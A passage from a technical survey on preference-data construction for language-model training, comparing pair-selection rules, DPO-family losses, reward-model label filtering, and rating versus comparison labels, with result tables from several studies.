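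They tested the chat models on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), IFEval (instructions that a program can check), TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. They tested the reward models on RewardBench 2. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the table shows the change from the starting model.

| Rule | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +0.024 | +0.028 | +0.056 | +0.077 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
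| Random-rejected, from 4 responses | +0.037 | −0.001 | +0.039 | +0.072 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| Best-versus-worst, from 30 responses | +0.022 | −0.016 | +0.150 | +0.289 | +0.111 | +0.318 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the average, or below 0.02 on RewardBench 2, as noise. By that standard, best-versus-worst was clearly ahead on both measures. Random-rejected, the rule used for Zephyr, did slightly worse than random pairs for DPO and about the same for reward models.

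Nearly all of the DPO gain from best-versus-worst came from TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. The starting model scored only 0.083 on AlpacaEval 2, which left far more room for improvement there than on the other tests. Without AlpacaEval 2, the average gain is 0.052 for best-versus-worst and 0.036 for random pairs, so best-versus-worst's lead shrinks from 0.065 to 0.016. The fall on IFEval may not mean much, because best-versus-worst raised the IFEval score by 0.067 when the researchers used Tülu 3's prompts.

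The comparison also changes both the selection rule and the number of responses. Best-versus-worst chose from 30 responses, while random-rejected chose from four. If quality is normally distributed, the expected quality gap between the two responses in a random-rejected pair is 1.37 standard deviations when choosing from four. Changing only the rule would raise this to 2.06, changing only the number of responses would raise it to 2.11, and changing both raises it to 4.09. The experiment doesn't include best-versus-worst from four responses or random-rejected from 30, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the rule. A developer with four responses per prompt shouldn't expect the full benefit.

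The researchers repeated the experiment with three more prompt collections, and each time best-versus-worst beat both other rules by at least 0.06 on the DPO average. Its advantage for reward models was less consistent. On Tülu 3's prompts, random pairs gave a gain of 0.360, compared with 0.344 for best-versus-worst.

### The gap in each dataset

One of the other six rules is Olmo 3's method, which uses no judge and pairs a large model's response with a small model's, here from Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Three more come from research on dueling bandits, a problem in which a learner repeatedly compares two options. Double Thompson Sampling and MaxMinLCB look for the best response and tend to pick two strong ones, while InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain. The last two, DRTS and DeltaUCB, are new methods that look for pairs with a large gap in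 quality.

The table lists all nine by the difference between the judge's average scores for the chosen and rejected responses.

| Rule | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | DPO gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Random-rejected | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.94 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
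| Random pair | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Large against small Qwen3 | 4.55 | 2.92 | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Best-versus-worst | 4.93 | 1.61 | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.318 |

For DPO, every rule with a gap below 1 gained less than 0.05, and every rule with a gap above 1.6 gained more than 0.1. Widening the gap beyond 1.6 brought no further improvement. A good chosen response was not enough by itself. Double Thompson Sampling had better chosen responses than DRTS, but its rejected responses were nearly as good, and the model learned little from these pairs.

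The table also helps explain why random-rejected did no better than random pairs. If quality were normally distributed, the gap between chosen and rejected scores would be about 20% wider for random-rejected, but the two methods' gaps were almost equal. Most responses scored close to the maximum of 5, so choosing the best of four responses instead of the better of two raised the average chosen score by only 0.22. The average rejected score rose by 0.25, because random-rejected picks the rejected response at random, while a random pair always rejects the worse of the two.

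Removing weak responses had a similar effect. When Melikidze and colleagues limited the pool to its 15 largest models, the DPO gain from DRTS fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With only the 15 smallest models, the gain was 0.073, and with the five largest and five smallest, it was 0.090. A developer who can generate only ten responses per prompt would do well to include some from weak models.

The Qwen3 pairs gave the best DPO result but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since the same two models wrote every pair. A reward model could do well on such data just by recognizing which model wrote a response, which wouldn't help it judge responses from other models. InfoMax had a gap of only 0.51, yet its reward model was about as good as those from random pairs and random-rejected. So a wide gap seems to matter less for reward models than for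 DPO, and variety more.

### Finding wide gaps with fewer ratings

Pairing the best response with the worst takes 30 ratings per prompt in this experiment. DRTS and DeltaUCB need two, because they predict which two responses will be furthest apart in quality, and the judge rates only those.

The predictions come from an existing reward model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers kept this model fixed and trained 20 small networks on top of it, each of which scores every response. The average of the 20 scores is the predicted reward $r$, and their standard deviation $s$ measures how uncertain the prediction is. Each response then has a plausible range from $r - \beta s$ to $r + \beta s$, where $\beta$ is 1 or 2.

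The two methods use these ranges in different ways:

- **DRTS** (double reversed Thompson sampling) draws a random score for each response from its range and takes the response with the highest. It then draws new scores and takes the response with the lowest.
- **DeltaUCB** picks the pair with the largest difference between the top of one response's range and the bottom of the other's. It involves no random draws.

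In both cases, the judge rates the two responses and the higher-rated one becomes the chosen response. After every 64 prompts, the researchers update the small networks with the new labels. Both methods sometimes pick a response because its score is uncertain, and the judge's ratings then improve later predictions.

For DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from either method gave better results than 60,000 pairs from random selection, random-rejected or the dueling-bandit rules. At two ratings per pair, 10,000 pairs require 20,000 ratings, while random-rejected requires 240,000 for 60,000 prompts. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the score from a full dataset of random pairs.

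The savings apply only to the judge. All 30 models still have to answer every prompt, which took about 600 GPU-hours for the full dataset, as long as rating all the responses. Selecting the pairs took another 32. Two ratings per prompt instead of 30 would cut the judge's share to about 40 GPU-hours, so the total would fall from 1,200 to about 670. (The researchers rated every response in advance so that they could compare rules, and didn't save anything themselves.)

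The methods are best seen as a substitute for best-versus-worst that uses fewer resources, not as an improvement on it. Their DPO gains of 0.127 and 0.120 exceed the 0.111 from best-versus-worst, but over five repeated runs they averaged 0.114 and 0.101. On the three other prompt collections, best-versus-worst beat both. The researchers also used the test results to tune the two methods' settings, while best-versus-worst has no such settings.

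### The same pairs with other losses

The order of the rules changed when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two related methods, IPO and SimPO. IPO trains toward a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected responses, whereas DPO always rewards a larger one. SimPO drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses.

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
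|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| Random-rejected | 0.036 | 0.135 | 0.181 |
| Best-versus-worst | 0.111 | 0.151 | 0.148 |
| Large against small Qwen3 | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |

With SimPO, random-rejected tied for first place and best-versus-worst did worse than random pairs. Repeated runs varied by about 0.015 for SimPO and 0.011 for IPO, so some of these differences could be due to chance, but best-versus-worst no longer had the large advantage it had under DPO. Random pairs with SimPO beat the best result with DPO, which suggests the loss can matter more than the choice of pairs. Most of the increase was again on AlpacaEval 2.

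All three losses used the same labels. If best-versus-worst pairs did well under DPO only because fewer of them were mislabeled, they should have kept that advantage under IPO and SimPO, unless wrong labels do less harm under those losses. That may be the case here, because the researchers trained for three passes over the data with DPO but only one with IPO and SimPO, and used a learning rate four times as high for DPO. A model trained on a wrong label three times has more opportunity to memorize it.

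### When the worst response is too bad

The Qwen3 pairs and best-versus-worst hint that DPO stops benefiting once the gap is wide enough. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that widening it further can even make results worse. The researchers used prompts from UltraFeedback and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote up to 200 responses per prompt (up to 400 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct), and a reward model scored them. The researchers then used DPO to train each model on pairs of its own responses.

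Training on best-versus-worst pairs raised Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for response length, from 23.8% to 45.2% with 5 responses per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. Using 60 or 400 responses therefore gave worse results than using 5. The other three models also failed to improve steadily as the number of responses grew.

To find out why, Xiao and colleagues picked responses from seven points in each prompt's distribution of scores: the highest, the lowest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. They trained four models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings, which produced 84 trained models. The table shows 11 of the pairings for Llama, from the later run with 400 responses per prompt.

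| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: 2 SD above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 SD above the mean | 28.4% | – |
| 1 SD above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| 1 SD below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| 2 SD below | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rejected response should be about two standard deviations below the mean. In the table, however, rejected responses anywhere from the mean down to two standard deviations below it worked about equally well, and only the very lowest did much worse.

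The fall is too large to be noise. In a run with 200 responses, the researchers also tried rejected responses three and four standard deviations below the mean. Few responses score that low, so the closest match is usually the lowest one, and these two tests nearly repeated best-versus-worst. The three results, including best-versus-worst itself, were 43.1%, 43.6% and 44.1%, against 48.1% for a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean.

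Their explanation is that the gap becomes too wide. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_r$, the expected gap between the highest and lowest of $n$ responses is roughly

$$2\sigma_r\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

As this grows, the DPO loss flattens out and the pair has less and less effect on the model.

The argument's weak point is that it puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, but that loss depends on the implied rewards of the model being trained. At the start of training, the model is identical to its reference, so every implied reward is zero and every pair has the same weight, however far apart the reward model scored the two responses. A pair's weight falls only as the model learns to separate its two responses. The weight is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the difference in implied reward, and $\sigma(-m)$ falls from 0.5 when $m$ is 0 to about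 0.05 when $m$ is 3.

The important factor, then, is how easily the model can tell the two responses apart. The training curves support this version of the argument. Of the six pairings that Xiao and colleagues tracked, best-versus-worst pairs reached the lowest loss but didn't give the best model, which the researchers see as a sign of overfitting.

The width of the gap doesn't explain the table very well either. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of 400 is about three standard deviations above the mean and the lowest about three below. Pairing the highest response with one two standard deviations below the mean gives a gap of about five standard deviations, and the win rate was 49.1%. Pairing the lowest with one two standard deviations above the mean gives about the same gap, but the win rate was only 39.4%. Real scores may be skewed in a way that makes the second gap wider,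 but pairing the lowest response with the highest widened the gap further and raised the win rate to 42.0%. The problem seems to be the lowest response itself. It could be broken in some obvious way, such as repeating itself or stopping halfway, and a model that already rarely makes that mistake learns little from being trained to avoid it.

In practice, Xiao and colleagues suggest using the highest-scoring of all $n$ responses as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring of five random responses as the rejected one. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, but this is still on the plateau. With this rule, performance generally improved as $n$ rose to 200, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct got slightly worse after 100.

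The benefit is small given how many responses must be generated. Llama reached a win rate of 49.1% when trained on pairs that matched the best of 400 responses with one scoring two standard deviations below the mean. Earlier researchers had reported 48.2% for the same model using the best and worst of only five responses, though Xiao and colleagues got 45.2% when they ran that method.

None of this is a reason to avoid best-versus-worst with four or five responses, where the worst is rarely an outlier. Nor does it conflict with the results of Melikidze and colleagues. With normal scores, the lowest of 30 responses averages 2.0 standard deviations below the mean, which is where Xiao and colleagues recommend finding the rejected response. (The scores in that experiment were skewed, so the real figure was probably lower.)

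### Best-versus-worst pairs for reward models

An earlier study compared random-rejected with best-versus-worst without changing the number of responses. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, wanted to improve a reward model without collecting more human labels. The name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N". Their method works as follows:

1. Train a preference model on human choices between pairs of responses.
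2. Have the language model write 64 responses to each new prompt.
3. Use the preference model to find the best and worst of the 64.
4. Mix these new pairs with the human-labeled ones in equal numbers and train a reward model on both.

The preference model compares two responses at a time, and 64 responses form 2,016 pairs. A knockout tournament can find the best and worst responses with only 94 comparisons. The first round takes 32 comparisons. A knockout among the 32 winners then finds the best response, and another among the 32 losers finds the worst, each taking 31 comparisons.

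The table gives the results for summaries of Reddit posts, with an 11-billion-parameter model. Accuracy is agreement with held-out human choices. For the win rate, the reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, and a separate model trained on human choices compared that summary with an ordinary one.

| Reward model's training data | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
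| With random pairs added | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| With best against random added | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| With best-versus-worst added | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Only the best-versus-worst rule improved both measures. It also did about as well as adding the same number of human-labeled pairs, or better. This result is better evidence for the rule itself than the comparison in ActiveUltraFeedback, though it comes from one dataset and older models.

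Pace and colleagues attribute the gain to more accurate labels. Label accuracy, as checked by GPT-4, rose with the number of responses, and so did the reward model's performance, up to 64 responses, the most they tried. With only two responses, the preference model had to label every pair, including the close ones, and the new data made the reward model worse.

They also proved a guarantee. Suppose the preference model's probability that one response beats another is never off by more than $\epsilon$. With enough responses, some pair will have a nearly certain winner, and the preference model will give that pair a probability of at least $1 - \epsilon$. The pair it picks has the highest probability of all, so its probability is at least as high, and the true probability can be at most $\epsilon$ lower. The picked pair is therefore labeled correctly with probability at least

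$$1 - 2\epsilon$$

The assumption is strong because it has to hold for every pair. Searching through many responses tends to turn up the ones that the preference model misjudges most, and a single badly overrated response would break the guarantee. Pace and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none with up to 64 responses.

Choosing pairs from 64 responses helped a reward model, while choosing them from 60 already hurt Llama under DPO. One likely reason is that a reward model also has to score bad responses, so it can learn something from even a very poor one. In addition, half of the training pairs in *West-of-N* came from people and included many close comparisons, so a reward model trained only on best-versus-worst pairs might not do as well.

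### Removing pairs that a reward model disputes

Developers can also improve a dataset after making the pairs. Djuhera and colleagues found that 20–30% of the labels in four open datasets conflicted with their reward model's scores. To test the effect of removing such pairs, they trained two models with DPO on each of five datasets, with and without the conflicting pairs, and averaged the scores on 14 benchmarks.

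| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B, all pairs | Llama, filtered | Qwen 2.5 7B, all pairs | Qwen, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 53.96 | 54.94 | 59.56 | 60.48 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 | 58.39 | 59.04 |
| ORPO mix | 52.09 | 52.96 | 58.52 | 59.09 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 51.36 | 57.02 | 58.56 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 | 58.11 | 58.82 |

The filter improved scores in all ten cases, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. These gains are large relative to the few points that DPO itself adds on these benchmarks. Llama scored 50.09 before DPO, and filtering UltraFeedback roughly doubled its gain from training, from 1.3 points to 2.8. The study did not compare the filtered data with a random subset of the same size, but it would be surprising if using less data were enough to help every time.

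The filter works even though it removes many correct labels. In the previous section's example, the reward model disagreed with the labels on 24% of the pairs, and just over half of those labels would be correct. Removing all of these pairs would still cut the share of wrong labels from 16% to about 7%.

The results were less clear when Djuhera and colleagues merged the five datasets. With only this filter applied to the mixture, Llama scored 51.74 and Qwen 57.77, below their scores from Tülu 3's data alone. They conclude that the filter isn't enough by itself. But the mixture also contained data from the four weaker datasets, and they report no score for the unfiltered mixture, so the filter may still have helped. With their final recipe, which also selected for well-written prompts and a balance of tasks, the models scored 56.04 and 62.05. Removing the reward model's filter from that recipe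 lowered both scores by about 3 points.

### Wrong labels and easy pairs

These results have two main explanations. The first is that a wider gap makes it more likely that the chosen response really is better. The second is that a model learns little from a pair it can already tell apart, which favors a narrower gap. Together they suggest that a moderate gap should work best.

Wrong labels explain most of the results for pairs with a narrow quality gap. They account for the poor results from random pairs in *West-of-N* and the benefit of removing disputed pairs, and probably for part of the weak DPO results when both responses were strong. They can't explain why Llama got worse as the number of responses grew from 20 to 400, because best-versus-worst labels should only become more accurate as the gap widens.

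Easy pairs can explain that decline, and they are also consistent with DPO gaining nothing from gaps wider than those of the Qwen3 pairs. But they can't be the only factor, because then the closest pairs would have been the most useful, and they were the least useful in both DPO studies.

By a rough calculation, if the scores have a correlation of 0.55 with quality, as in the earlier example of responses from a single model, best-versus-worst would mislabel about 16% of pairs with 5 responses, 5% with 20 and 2% with 60. Going beyond 20 responses removes few further errors, while the worst response keeps getting worse, so the best balance might be near 20. This matches the results of Xiao and colleagues, where Llama's win rate was highest with 20.

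Neither explanation explains all the results. The Qwen3 pairs had a moderate gap and still made a poor reward model, which probably has more to do with variety. A narrow gap can lead to wrong labels, but even when the label is right, the difference may be too subtle for the model to learn. Either problem could be why Xiao and colleagues found that the loss hardly fell when both responses came from the top of the distribution. One way to find out would be to have a much better judge relabel the close pairs and train on them again. If the model then improved, the labels were the problem.

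## Evidence on whether ratings or comparisons train better models

A fair test of whether ratings or rankings train better models needs both kinds of label for the same responses, preferably from the same labelers. UltraFeedback contains ratings and Nectar contains rankings, but they also have different prompts and responses, which could account for any difference between models trained on them.

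Ratings and comparisons often require different training losses and leave different numbers of usable pairs after ties are removed. The format of the final test can also affect the result. In the best-of-64 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the reward model trained on choices did better only when people judged its picks by comparing responses rather than rating them. A study may also change both what the labeler sees and the form of the answer, though the two most useful studies each changed only one.

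### The same responses, rated and compared

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected ratings and comparisons for the same pairs of responses to about 10,000 prompts. Humans gave all the labels, so the results may not apply to AI judges.

Annotators saw a prompt with two responses and first rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then said which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't choose a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid. Most pairs had three to five annotators. The researchers averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where those three were still far apart, and dropped another 22% where the average rounded to zero, meaning neither response was clearly preferred. That left 7,118 pairs.

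The annotators could see both responses while rating them, so the study compares ratings with preferences but doesn't test whether showing the responses separately or together makes a difference. The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the preference. This agreement is probably higher than it would otherwise be, because the same people gave both labels, one after the other.

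The comparisons still added some information. When two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. About 27% of all pairs had equal ratings, so roughly 12% of all pairs had a preferred response despite the tie. In about 7% of pairs, the ratings differed but the preferences averaged out to zero.

### Reward models from each kind of label

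The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training method | Labels | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on all five qualities | Ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness | Ratings | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | Comparisons | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry weighted by preference strength | Comparisons | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then weighted Bradley–Terry | Both | 93.7 |
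| The same, with extrapolation | Both | 94.1 |

Extrapolation means moving the model's weights further in the direction in which the second stage of training had already moved them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the labels. Plain Bradley–Terry, which ignores how strongly annotators preferred the winner, did worst. When training included that information, comparisons did about as well as ratings.

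The study has no repeated runs, so it's hard to say how much of this is chance, but two results give a rough idea. RewardBench has 2,985 items, which gives a score near 93 a standard error of about half a point. The researchers also retrained the 93.7 model without 42 prompts (0.42% of the total) that they had found overlapped with RewardBench, and the score fell to 93.3. Some of that drop could come from losing an unfair advantage, but it may well be ordinary variation between runs.

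By these guides, the 1.5-point gap between plain Bradley–Terry and helpfulness regression is probably real, but the 0.3-point gap between regression and weighted Bradley–Terry could easily be chance. The benefit of combining the labels is doubtful, since the retrained model is only 0.3 points ahead of regression alone. The final score of 94.1 came after a search over 29 extrapolation settings, which makes a lucky result more likely. The researchers also used RewardBench scores to pick the checkpoint they reported for each method.

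The source of a benchmark's labels can affect scores much more than the choice between ratings and comparisons. The model that scored 94.1 came within about 2 points of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on the parts of RewardBench's hard chat category with human labels, but trailed it by 11 to 19 points on the parts with GPT-4 labels. Skywork's training data included GPT-4's judgments, which probably explains the larger gap.

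Reward models with the same accuracy can have different uses. The model trained on helpfulness ratings gives scores that mostly fall between 0 and 4, like its training labels, so a developer can discard every response that scores below 2. The 94.1 model's scores, like those of any Bradley–Terry model, are only relative. On RewardBench they ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the chosen or the rejected response.

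### Ratings converted to pairs

Most developers who collect ratings convert them to pairs, but the study by Wang and colleagues has some evidence against doing so. They report that Bradley–Terry models trained on converted ratings performed disappointingly in early experiments. They later took the helpfulness regression model, which scored 93.0, and trained it further on pairs made from the same ratings. It then scored 92.9, compared with 93.7 when the second stage used real comparisons.

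This test favors comparisons. The model had already learned from the ratings in the first stage, so it had little left to learn from them in the second, while the comparisons were new. The 0.8-point gap is also no larger than the effect of cleaning the data. Putting back the 10% of pairs with widely different verdicts lowered the score from 93.7 to 92.7.

The DPO results are more convincing. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on each set of pairs and searched for good settings in the same way each time. The table includes Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts.

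| Training data | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Comparisons | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Ratings converted to pairs | 8.61 | 32.6 | 47.7 |

Training on comparisons beat training on ratings by 7.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 5.1 on Arena-Hard (about 3.6 and 2.6 standard errors). Those standard errors cover only the choice of test prompts, so variation between training runs could have contributed to the gaps, but 7.8 points would be a lot for chance alone.

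The two models scored nearly the same on MT-Bench. MT-Bench uses ratings, while AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use pairwise verdicts, so this could be another case of models doing better on tests that use the format of their training data. DPO on either kind of data made the model worse on Arena-Hard.

### Scoring responses alone or two at a time

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, ran a similar test with AI judges:

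1. They collected responses to ShareGPT prompts, which come from real chatbot conversations, from a pool of 17 open models.
2. Llama 3.1 70B scored four responses to each prompt from 0 to 9, using six different judging prompts. One judging prompt showed a single response. The other five showed two responses and asked for a score for each, and the researchers averaged the scores over both orders.
3. They made 30,000 preference pairs from each set of scores and used DPO to train Tülu 3 8B, starting from the version before preference training.
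4. They tested each model on five benchmarks and averaged the results on a 100-point scale.

The paper calls the prompts with two responses "pairwise", but the judge always scored responses rather than choosing between them. The experiment therefore tests whether a judge should see the competing response while scoring, a factor that Wang and colleagues held constant.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a different judge and then with different prompts. The starting model averaged 34.0.

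| Judge and source of prompts | Scored alone | Scored in pairs, simplest prompt | Scored in pairs, all five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, ShareGPT | 43.5 | 41.5 | 40.3–41.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, ShareGPT | 43.4 | 41.3 | 40.8–41.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, UltraFeedback | 42.7 | 41.3 | 40.5–41.9 |

(Three of the averages printed in the paper don't match their own columns, so these are recalculated from the benchmark scores.)

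Scoring each response on its own did best in all three settings. In each setting, it also beat the simplest paired prompt on every benchmark. One of these, LiveBench, has questions with checkable answers, so the advantage is not limited to scores given by another AI judge.

He and colleagues also report no repeated runs, but the five paired prompts give a rough idea of the noise. Within each setting, the prompts' averages had a standard deviation of about 0.5, which includes both variation between runs and any real effect of the prompt. Scoring alone beat the mean of the five by 1.5 to 2.2 points, which is probably more than run-to-run variation but small next to the roughly 9 points that DPO added.

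More elaborate judging prompts didn't help. General guidelines and written explanations made little consistent difference, and a checklist of questions specific to each prompt came last in all three settings. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the checklists, so higher-quality checklists might have done better. The study tried these additions only with paired scoring, so it doesn't show whether they would help a judge that sees one response.

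### Why the coarser scores may have worked better

He and colleagues suggest that reading two responses at once overloads the judge, but ties are at least as likely an explanation. When the judge scores responses one at a time, its whole-number scores often tie, which removes close pairs from the training data. When it sees two responses together, averaging its scores over both orders produces half points, which break some of those ties and keep more close pairs in the data.

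Other results from the same study fit this explanation. Every finer score the researchers tried gave a worse model than a single whole number:

- The average of five scores, sampled with some randomness, lowered the benchmark average by 1.9 points.
- The mean of the judge's token probabilities lowered it by 1.4.
- Scores from a Skywork reward model, which can take any value, also lowered it by 1.4, even though that model scores 94.3 on RewardBench and Llama 3.1 70B only 84.0.

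The second result is surprising because the mean of the probabilities is usually the more accurate way to read a judge's score. But benchmark accuracy counts every pair, while a developer trains only on the pairs left after filtering, and coarse scores roughly filter out close calls. In the same study, training on pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 points produced a better model than training on pairs that differed by 1.

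If this is right, the advantage of scoring alone should shrink or disappear when a developer applies the same minimum gap to every kind of score. A developer could then use the finer scores and choose the cutoff deliberately.

### Judges trained to score or to compare

Developers can also train the judge itself. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train judges that reason before answering. Some judges compared two responses, and others scored a single response from 0 to 10. Both kinds learned from the same 22,000 pairs of responses. The researchers made each pair in a way that told them which response was better. For example, the rejected response to a mathematics problem had a wrong final answer.

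The scoring judge received no ratings in training. It scored the two responses in separate calls and earned a reward when it gave the better one the higher score. So this experiment keeps the training labels the same and changes only how the judge works.

The table shows results on PPE Correctness, a test of about 12,700 response pairs, each with one objectively correct answer and one wrong one. A judge that compares the two responses counts as right only if it picks the correct one in both presentation orders.

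| Judge | Right | Tied or reversed | Accuracy, ties and reversals count half | Accuracy, ties and reversals dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, comparing | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% | 61.6% |
| 8B, scoring | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% | 59.4% |
| 70B, comparing | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.2% | 78.4% |
| 70B, scoring | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% | 75.3% |

Scoring is clearly ahead in the first column, which Whitehouse and colleagues emphasize, but that measure counts a reversed verdict as an error. If ties and reversals get half credit, which is what a coin flip would earn on average, the two kinds of judge perform equally well.

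If a developer drops ties and reversals, the small scoring judge would label about 91 of every 100 pairs, 54 of them correctly. The small comparing judge would label about 71, 44 of them correctly. Its labels are fewer but slightly more accurate, probably because the pairs it drops are the harder ones. The comparing judge also wrote more, using about 500 tokens of reasoning per call, compared with 300 to 400 for the scoring judge.

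On JudgeBench, the small scoring judge was right on 57.7% of pairs and the small comparing judge on 45.4%, but the two large judges tied at 60.0%. After half credit, the difference between the small judges falls to about 3 points, which means little because this version of JudgeBench has only 350 pairs. The tie between the large judges suggests that the advantage of scoring shrinks as comparing judges become more consistent, which would matter for the judges of 2026.

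Two other studies disagree. *GRAM* (2025) trained scoring and comparing reward models on the same preference data and found that the comparing models generalized better to new tests. Wang and colleagues found the opposite on RewardBench, where their model that read both responses and named the better one scored 90.0, below the 91.5 of a plain Bradley–Terry scoring model. Training the comparing model to write a justification as well lowered its score to 88.1. In both studies, the comparing models produced text and the scoring models had a new output layer, so the format was not the only difference.

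*ReinDriveGen* (2026) compared two models for judging generated images of vehicles, both using the same frozen image encoder. The model given two images together was right on 95% of test pairs, compared with 91% for the model that scored each image alone. The shared encoder makes this a cleaner comparison, but defects in car images may have little in common with weaknesses in chat responses.

### Matched tests outside chat

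Few matched tests use AI labels, and one of them concerns a very different task. *Learning LLM Preference over Intra-Dialogue Pairs* (2025) used labels from a language model to pretrain a small classifier that detects what a speaker in a dialogue wants, then fine-tuned it on varying amounts of human-labeled data.

| Share of human labels used | No pretraining | Pretrained on single labels | Pretrained on pairwise labels |
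|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27.3% | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| 5% | 29.5% | 33.4% | 45.8% |
| 10% | 34.7% | 47.2% | 52.1% |
| 25% | 69.6% | 77.3% | 78.4% |

Pairwise labels gave better results at every level of human labeling, by as much as 12 points when human labels were scarce but only 1 point when they were plentiful. The large gaps suggest that format can matter a lot when a model learns almost entirely from AI labels, as in most AI-labeled preference training. But the single labels here identified a speaker's intent rather than rating quality, so the result is weak evidence about 1-to-10 scales.

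The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) favors ratings. The developers trained two reward models with the same architecture, one on human scores for single images and the other on human choices between two images. The images for both came from the same pool of generators. They then used each reward model to train an image generator. Judging by the examples they show, the generator trained with the ratings-based model produced finer texture and fewer visible faults.

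### How much a more accurate reward model helps

A newer benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), had prompted judges both pick the best of four responses and rate each response alone. It lists only the better of the two scores for each judge, so the results don't show which method is more accurate. Most prompts have one correct response and three incorrect ones, which makes the test harder because guessing gets 25% instead of 50%. Judges trained to compare two responses don't fit this design, and *CE-RM* (2026) leaves them out of its RewardBench 2 results for that reason.

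The choice of starting model can affect a reward model's score more than label format does. On the benchmark, with the same training data, the best reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8, and the best one built on Tülu 3 8B before its preference training scored 68.2. That 4.6-point difference is three times the largest gap between ratings and comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The information given to the judge can matter just as much. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), giving judges a reference answer raised the accuracy of their single ratings from 67.8% to 73.6%, averaged over 11 open models.

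Whether a small gain in accuracy is worth pursuing depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses, and the models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The scores mattered much less in reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced chat models of about the same quality, as long as the reward model and the chat model started from the same model and were trained on similar prompts. A reward model built on a different starting model often gave worse results even when its benchmark score was higher.

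## Training on whole rankings and on score gaps

A preference pair leaves out the prompt's other responses and doesn't show how much better one response is than the other. Listwise losses use all the responses to a prompt at once. Some other losses still use pairs but add the gap between the judge's scores.

### The Plackett–Luce form of DPO

Rafailov and colleagues derived a version of DPO for rankings but didn't test it. Let $s_i = \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_i)$ be the implied reward of the response in place $i$. The loss for one ranking is the negative log of its Plackett–Luce probability:

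$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{s_j}}$$

For three responses ranked A, B, C, this gives two terms, one for each choice:

$$\log\big(1 + e^{s_B-s_A} + e^{s_C-s_A}\big) + \log\big(1 + e^{s_C-s_B}\big)$$

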